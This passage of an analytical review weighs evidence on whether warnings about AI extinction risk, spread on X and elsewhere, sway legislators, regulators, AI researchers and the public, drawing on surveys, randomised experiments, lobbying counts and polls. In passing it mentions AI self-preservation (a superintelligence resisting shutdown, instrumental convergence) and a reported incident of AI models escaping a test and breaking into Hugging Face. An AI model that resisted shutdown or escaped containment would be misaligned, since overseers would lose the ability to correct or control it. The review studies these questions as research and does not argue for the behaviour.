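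Briefings have so far produced signatures, debates and amendments, but no law. An older campaign in lgonza's comparison, the Big Ask, did better. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had the advantage of 120 to 150 staff and an issue that most people already accepted. Still, the Big Ask suggests that pressure from large numbers of constituents can lead to a decision, as it did when Twitter barely existed. X could help to organise that kind of pressure today if the people it reaches write to their own representatives.

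### Regulators

Regulators don't stand for election, so they have less reason than legislators to follow what any party's supporters tweet. Neither of the tweet studies measured how regulators respond. Gilardi and colleagues included tweets by public administrations in their model, but only as a control. Any claim that posts on X influence regulators therefore has to rest on what we know about how regulators take advice, most of which they receive through formal channels.

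Public consultations are one way to reach officials. The federal consultation that Wasil mentioned in his emails was a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on technology policy. He helped write a response of more than 20 pages and later wished he had made it much shorter. He needed no followers or introduction to submit it, and it gave the officials working on the subject a detailed proposal.

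In October 2024 the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the working groups writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Bareis and colleagues note. This gave a prominent believer in extinction risk a direct part in drafting rules. But his standing as a scientist was good reason to choose him, whether or not anyone was sharing his warnings.

The third channel is private meetings, and the AI industry gets far more of them than campaigners do. Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters. ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy and the UK's AI Security Institute, the industry and its supporters had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its subsidiary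 DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. These figures overstate ControlAI's disadvantage because it concentrates on backbench politicians rather than ministers, but officials in that department hear from companies far more often than from anyone warning about extinction.

X might matter more at the government institutes that test AI models. They recruit people with technical backgrounds, many of whom presumably read the same accounts as researchers at AI companies. A warning on X could reach these staff within hours, without passing through a minister or a newspaper. It might not change which risks they test for, since they also see the test results themselves. Freedom of information requests could provide evidence of influence if they turned up messages in which officials share a post and discuss what to do about it.

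## Do these arguments change the views of AI researchers and other academics?

Politicians seem to take AI extinction risk seriously largely because famous researchers do, so a post that changed researchers' minds could matter a lot. There is very little evidence that any post has. The closest thing to a direct test was part of Field's survey of 111 AI experts, and it used short texts instead of posts.

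### What happened when experts read the arguments

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. About 10% answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Experts who were already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

He first asked respondents how well they knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for the extinction argument's premise that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to keep running. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. This was more than a year after the open letters of 2023, since one of the texts in the survey came out in June 2024. Some respondents must have known the idea without the term, since 51% agreed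 that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but worried people also seek out the research, and the sample included safety researchers, who are both worried and well read. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (-0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

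In the reading test, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. One text was an excerpt about the difficulty of controlling AI by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, which is mostly not about AI. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that discussed preventing malicious use of AI and didn't mention extinction.

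After reading, respondents were slightly more concerned on average, but the shift was too small to establish that the texts had any effect. The *WIRED* article produced much the same response as the warnings, so the shift may have come from spending five minutes thinking about AI, or from answering the same questions twice.

However, the test was too small to show that the arguments don't work. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. Answers to most statements had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more, which is large on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but it could still have missed a modest change.

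Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, though the differences between texts were not statistically significant. The texts differed in both author and content, so we can't tell whether readers trusted Russell or liked his argument. Field cites about 100 interviews with AI experts from 2022, in which the researcher Vael Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers. Both explanations are consistent with this. One of Field's respondents complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and many popular posts about extinction would probably get the same reaction.

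### What researchers believe

Among Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a survey with only one of these questions would have made them look much more alarmed or much more relaxed than they are.

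Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a larger survey, run from University College London, in which 3,718 AI researchers from more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Karanam takes this as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

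The question measures salience, though, since respondents could name only their biggest worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still answer "misinformation", which is already happening. The total for existential risk also depends on the categories used, because "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately. Together the four categories come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Even so, roughly nine in ten researchers named something else, so warnings about extinction have clearly not made it the main worry for most of the field.

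The newest large survey to ask researchers for a probability dates from October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One version of the question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

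AI Impacts, which runs this survey, said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 round were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 figures to compare AI models' estimates with humans'. No comparable survey shows what researchers thought before and after Coxon's thread.

More recent surveys ask different questions:

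| Survey | When | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Chance of a catastrophe within five years from each of 24 AI risks | Over 10% for 18 of the risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
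| A survey of AI researchers described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* | Reported November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in the first result, which looks the most alarming. The third result is about policy, and a researcher might want to slow AI development because of cyberattacks or unemployment rather than extinction.

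### Why a change in the average wouldn't show that posts caused it

In AI Impacts' surveys from 2016, 2022 and October 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median stayed at 5% even though the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts, and the open letters came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

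An unchanged median is weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many could raise their estimates from 2% to 4% without changing the median. Some researchers may also have become more worried while others, annoyed by the warnings, became less so.

Over the same period, researchers came to expect much faster AI progress. The median year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the survey a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is a far more likely cause of the change than posts about extinction.

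A change in forecasts like this can raise estimates of catastrophe without anyone finding a new argument persuasive. Suppose a researcher accepts the Forecasting Research Institute panel's medians and, for simplicity, considers only slow and rapid progress. If rapid progress has a one in four chance, the risk of catastrophe is:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If a year of breakthroughs persuades the same researcher that rapid progress has a three in four chance, the risk becomes:

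0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

The estimate has doubled, and the researcher need not have opened X.

Many insiders cite progress when they explain their concern. In a comment included in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter by AI company employees, signer Stephanie Chan wrote that after a decade in AI she kept being surprised by how fast it advanced, however often she updated her predictions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic who attended a safety event that October writes that university researchers remain a bit more cautious about speculation, but that existing capabilities leave little need for it. The academic adds that some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon and "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

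An average can also change because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially. Selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the discussion began. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023.

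Public statements are an even worse guide to changes in belief. Two days after Coxon's thread, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In April 2023, Christiano, who helped develop a standard method for training language models on human feedback, had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The thread may have prompted him to speak, but it can't have introduced him to the argument. John Schulman, another signer of the July letter, said he signed partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A letter like that can change which views researchers consider acceptable to express without changing anyone's mind.

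Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with its randomly re-ranked feeds and repeated surveys, on AI researchers.

### The fight between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

In 2023 many academics encountered the extinction argument on Twitter during a fight between AI safety researchers, who worried about losing control of future systems, and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. The disagreement was several years old, but the Future of Life Institute's pause letter made it much more visible. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who promptly published a statement objecting to the letter's focus on imagined future systems.

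*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) catalogues what the AI ethics and AI safety camps said about each other. Ethics researchers accused the safety camp of believing the industry's hype, and of putting probabilities on catastrophe without evidence or clearly explaining how it would happen. They called it a narrow, privileged group that worried about extinction because its members were unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way. Some traced its ideas to eugenics. Ethics researchers also argued that talk of extinction helps AI companies.

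Safety researchers replied that the ethics camp dismissed future dangers with insults like "fearmongering", "fetish" and "pseudo-religious" rather than sound arguments. They objected to language models being called "spicy autocorrect" when the models were improving so quickly. Some compared working only on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Ethics researchers complained that people had dismissed their subjects as "pet issues", and that some in the safety camp had gloated about getting more media attention.

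Most of this criticism concerns motives and character, which is unlikely to persuade the people it targets. But Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to a factual disagreement about how likely people are to build AI systems they can't control. Both camps want stronger regulation and think that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. Many researchers belong to neither camp, and Bristow and colleagues think that social and traditional media overstate the conflict. They withheld some of their references to protect the people involved, which suggests how bitter the dispute had become.

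In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) describes taking part in what she calls the "AI Twitter wars". She recalls that the factions "closed ranks" and left little room for dialogue. Her part in the arguments led to an invitation to write for a handbook on AI ethics. That chapter became the first of her thesis, and it tries to explain why the two sides kept talking past each other. She is only one academic, and she remained sceptical of claims that language models are close to conscious, but the link between Twitter and what she worked on is unusually clear.

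### Do posts affect what academics read and cite?

The best experiments on this question come from medicine, biology and economics. They measured whether posts about academic papers bring the papers more attention or citations, or help the researchers' careers, and none tested posts about AI extinction.

Papers that people tweet about more also tend to get more citations, but good papers would attract both anyway. To test whether tweeting itself increases citations, Jessica Luc and colleagues ran a randomised trial in heart and chest surgery, published in 2021 as *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* A network of surgeons with a combined following of about 53,000 tweeted 56 randomly chosen articles and did not tweet another 56. After a year, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average and the others 0.7. That is a surprisingly large effect for a few tweets, and when Phil Davis,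 who studies scholarly publishing, reanalysed the trial for the blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, he found no citation benefit.

A longer experiment also casts doubt on whether tweeting about papers gets them cited more. For *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Trevor Branch and ten other life scientists with large followings picked five articles from the same month's issue of a journal and tweeted one at random, repeating this 110 times. Downloads of the tweeted articles immediately rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the others. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tweets may still have increased citations slightly, but they had a much larger effect on downloads.

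AI research might be different, because researchers face thousands of new papers and many rely on X to choose what to read. Iain Weissburg and colleagues (2024) studied more than 8,000 machine learning papers, comparing those shared by two popular Twitter accounts with similar papers that the accounts hadn't shared. The median citation count was two to three times higher for the shared papers. But the account owners choose papers they expect to be important, and matching can't fully correct for this, so the true effect of sharing is probably much smaller.

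Social media posts may influence some academic decisions more easily than they influence citations. In a field experiment on hiring in economics, Jingyi Qiu and colleagues (2024) tweeted 519 papers by candidates for academic jobs and had prominent economists share a random half of them. The candidates whose papers were shared received about one more invitation to a campus interview than the others. Hiring committees have to choose among many similar candidates in a few weeks, so a little extra attention can matter. Posts may have less effect on whether AI researchers think AI might kill everyone, because they have no deadline for deciding and most already have an opinion.

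Warnings on X sometimes end up in academic writing. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) discusses the September warnings in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and cites Hubinger's public support for Coxon along with higher estimates from other researchers. But he had published an essay on AI doomsday scenarios on 9 August, a month before Coxon resigned, so the thread gave him new material for a subject he was already writing about.

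## Does an argument about AI extinction change people's minds?

Warnings about AI catastrophe barely changed the answers of the experts in Field's survey. The public should be easier to persuade, since most people have heard less about the subject and have no position to defend. When researchers and campaigners show members of the public a warning and then ask for their views, concern usually rises, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the study's design.

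### Studies without a control group

The crudest way to test this is to show people a warning and then ask whether it changed their minds. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophes such as human extinction. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. 79% said they were at least slightly more concerned, and 52% moderately or much more concerned.

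Wilson didn't ask how concerned people were beforehand, so he had to rely on their own account of any change. The question offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", and a fifth of the respondents were his friends and relatives. People in studies also tend to give the answer they think the researcher wants (a demand effect), and that answer was easy to guess because he had just given them a warning about AI. Wilson describes the study as a pilot but also says it confirms that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable", which is more than this design can show.

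Asking people the same questions before and after they see an argument is a better way to test whether it changes their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential threats, did this with 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten surveys of 50. Before and after reading a news article or watching a video, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants moved AI up their ranking or added it for the first time.

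The ranking result is hard to interpret because the Observatory counted only movement in the expected direction. Also, someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will think of AI when asked what might do that, whether or not the video was convincing. The average estimate is more informative because people who became less worried lower it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the same design at a Harvard event in March 2026. Over about an hour, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a Harvard physicist then put objections to him. The median attendee estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards.

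The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates how much attendees' estimates changed. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised them, none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show that the event reassured experts. If the pattern holds elsewhere, campaigning on X is less promising, because the feed presumably shows most warnings to people who already read about AI.

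These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, so they may have been unusually open to the argument. They answered the second survey in the room right after the talk, which adds social pressure even to an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the effect. Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk, though he and his co-author describe most of these problems in it.

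A before-and-after survey doesn't show how people would have answered the second time if they had read something irrelevant. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* includes a check for this. Across four polls, about 570 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument was a dummy. It was introduced as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but it was actually about how AI might contribute a lot to music production.

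In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The music argument was the third worst at raising estimates, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. The polls are "small and scrappy", as AI Impacts says, but they suggest that much of the movement in such surveys is noise, so counting only the people who raised their estimates could overstate how many became more worried.

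In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Replies to posts on X also contain counterarguments, so a warning may persuade fewer people there than it would on its own.

The Observatory's 6.8-point increase is five times as large as the one AI Impacts found. Format may explain some of the difference, because the Observatory used full news items, and its videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than its articles did. Demand effects may also explain some of it, but neither study can separate them from the effect of format.

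### Three randomised experiments

The strongest evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

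Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups, so differences in the groups' answers probably come from what they read. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

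Participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI would cause the outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The first experiment used only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question did not separate how likely a harm was from how bad it would be, so they added the other two.

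The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four of them would probably look significant by chance.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
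|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Warnings about extinction change what people say about AI. The effect is modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but five headlines are very little exposure. The effect is clearest on beliefs about what AI could do, and someone can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one.

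Participants rated existential risks lower than immediate ones for both capability and likelihood, but rated the impact of the two about the same. It is more likely that they used the top of the scale for anything serious, or didn't picture extinction very concretely, than that they thought the end of humanity would matter roughly as much as biased decisions or job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The Observatory's participants and most of Wilson's also came from Prolific. One reader of the Observatory's results warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, which helps, but Prolific users may still respond to headlines differently from other people.

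### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* supported the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper responding to the editorial, quotes another line calling narratives about existential risk fearmongering.

Hoes and Gilardi tested for this distraction and found no consistent sign of it. In the first experiment, extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms. The only result in the other direction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging from the reported p-values, the third experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of the ten-point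 ratings of immediate harms, so any distracting effect on individual readers is probably small.

Demand effects are also less of a worry here. Participants could easily guess that headlines about extinction were supposed to make them say they feared extinction, but it was much less obvious how the headlines were supposed to affect their views on misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes does not seem to have wanted to vindicate the AI safety movement either, since she announced the result in a post that referred to "sci-fi doom".

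However, a participant can give every risk a high rating, while newspapers have limited front-page space, legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money. Extinction could therefore take space, time and money away from other harms even if no reader cares less about them. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

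In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side used public data to check whether attention to extinction risk was crowding out concern about AI's present harms, and posted the results on a forum for effective altruists. Funding for work on present harms seemed to be growing. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the spring's open letters, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Prominent critics of the industry, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during the surge of extinction coverage than before it.

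Search data gave similar results. The review estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, after accounting for general interest in AI. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Searches about copyright fell somewhat, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about the same amount.

This evidence is weak, as the review says. ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, so present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so any effect on funding might not have appeared yet. But if talk of extinction had severely distracted people from present harms, some of these numbers should have fallen, and President Biden's executive order on AI that October would probably not have dealt with bias, privacy,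 fraud and job losses at such length.

The best example of crowding out is the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extinction. The review's response is that an international summit is a sensible place to discuss global dangers and that countries can deal with bias at home. That may be right, but an agenda with four slots forces organizers to choose among risks. The claim that extinction risk distracts from other problems is most plausible for events like this, and much less plausible for the public's concerns.

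### Which messages work best?

Even if extinction warnings raise concern, other messages might do more to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something like signing a petition. Jobs came first and children also did well, while existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes.

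Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In its June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% worry about losing control of AI. By that measure, people don't dismiss the danger of extinction, but they don't consider it a priority.

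Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement most often said other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought people would keep it under control. More evidence that AI could kill everyone would do little to persuade someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent.

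Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to grasp exponential growth. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. Their results also count against the first explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, even though both are about mass death. One difference is that people already know what a nuclear bomb or a plague does.

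A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not whether any message changes their minds. The message chosen least often might still persuade many people if they saw it alone. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and clicking on a message about jobs is much easier than writing to a senator. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the issue with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

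A further problem for campaigners who mainly want to prevent extinction is that concern about children might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it would lead to safety testing and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks, but they acknowledge that campaigns could stop at something like parental controls.

They also looked for the people most likely to respond. A statistical model sorted the respondents in the five countries into 20 segments, and the paper recommends two of them:

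| Segment | Estimated size in the five countries | Main concerns about AI | Why campaigners might want them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-Positive Urbanites | 20.2 million | Their own jobs and finances | Educated, heavy users of AI, often join protests |
| World Guardians | 31.2 million | AI decisions in war (57%) and politics (54%), harm to future generations | Vote and sign petitions, and 60% want more regulation |

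World Guardians seem to be the better audience for a warning about extinction, since they already worry about dangers to the wider world. They may be hard to reach on X, because they tend to be older and prefer television news.

Real incidents may make the danger easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants used dials to register their reactions to a script. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of OpenAI's models escaping from a test and breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious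 says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that risks people had seen as fearmongering now seemed real.

The groups were small and made up of different people, and Engagious gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that the risk sounds like a Hollywood film. The result still makes sense, because an incident is evidence against the objection that the risk is only speculation. Participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those regulations might not need the extinction argument.

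Other hints about which content changes minds are weaker. In Wilson's pilot, 68% of those who read a story about people gradually losing control of AI became moderately or much more concerned, the highest share of the four texts. But the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance, and readers spent longest on the story. In the AI Impacts polls, the arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools. Arguments about AI as a rival species came next.

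### Do famous experts help?

García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser, found that British parliamentarians started to take extinction seriously when they saw the famous names under the 2023 statement. The public may respond differently, since the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk among those AI Impacts tested.

That may be an unintended effect of the argument's wording. The argument included a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts estimate, while the median respondent had started at 11%. One reader of the results suggested that people moved their answers towards the experts' number, which for most meant lowering them. Campaigners who quote the median AI researcher's estimate could reassure people in the same way.

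Wilson's text about worried experts raised concern slightly more than the average of his four texts, even though people spent only a minute and a half on it. Conservatives in the July focus groups were unmoved by warnings from the heads of AI companies, but we don't know from this how they would respond to a scientist with no financial interest in AI.

One commenter on the Observatory's study credited the success of a CNN video to Stephen Hawking's reputation. Another thought it succeeded because James Barrat, who also appears in it, is a good speaker. Researchers would have to give different messengers the same words to settle that sort of question, and none of these studies did.

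### How long do the effects last?

None of these studies surveyed people again days or weeks later. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but didn't check whether its own did. The closest evidence comes from recent experiments on other topics, in which people talked with chatbots or human persuaders.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably to some of them. That group's opinion of social media improved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the improvement remained three weeks later. Effects faded much more in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the chatbot's effect was 14% of its original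 size and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded at similar rates, between 1 and 4 points would remain. This is only a rough estimate, because people might remember the idea that their children could die for longer than a conversation about ordinary politics, or they might stop thinking about it sooner because it is frightening.

A lasting change in belief may still not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot made people over 10 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Giving people information, for example, worked relatively well for changing attitudes but had no such advantage for changing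 behaviour. A thread that clearly explains why a superintelligence would resist being switched off might therefore convince many readers without getting them to contact their representatives.

### How is a post in a feed different?

Participants in these experiments saw the message because they were paid to or had come to hear it, whereas people on X can scroll past. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was looking at social media on her way home from the school drop-off in September 2026 when she came across AI insiders' warnings of human extinction and "stopped dead in her tracks". A post can clearly have that effect on someone, but reporters don't interview the people who scroll past, so her story doesn't show how common the reaction is.

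Velez and colleagues compared occasional arguments with a single assigned conversation, though they used a chatbot and studied opinion on universal basic income rather than AI extinction. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had one assigned conversation in which it openly argued against their views. The occasional arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation shifted it by 0.36, which on a yes-or-no vote would be changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

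Part of the reason is that 40% of the first group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added prompts about economics to the home page. But even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the assigned conversation. A passing mention seems to persuade far less than an argument people have to engage with.

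Most posts are closer to the passing mention. If the same ratio applied to extinction warnings, a message that raised estimates by 6.8 points in a survey would raise them by about 0.6 points among people who came across it in ordinary use. The real effect could be larger, because a post can argue openly, while the chatbot had to be subtle, and because the post may come from someone the reader trusts. It could also be smaller, because readers can scroll straight on to something more entertaining.

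The gap should be smaller for an event like Coxon's resignation, because many people looked for his thread after hearing about it and presumably read it with some care. But they chose to read it, as the Harvard audience chose to attend, so their reactions are a poor guide to how other people would respond.

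## Has public opinion moved, and is social media the reason?

On the best available measure, Americans were no more concerned about AI extinction in April 2026 than three years earlier. If warnings on social media were making them more afraid, national polls should show concern rising. Concern may have risen since April, but the polls from autumn 2026 can't show how much of any rise came from posts on X.

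### Has concern about extinction grown?

Measuring a trend in opinion requires asking a question in the same words each time, because rewording it can change the results by more than opinion changes in a year. Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI are one-off, but the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

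YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the letter calling for a six-month pause. YouGov (2023) asked it again in a smaller survey that November. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2026) reports the result from five months before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread.

| When YouGov asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | Sample |
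|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 1,989 |
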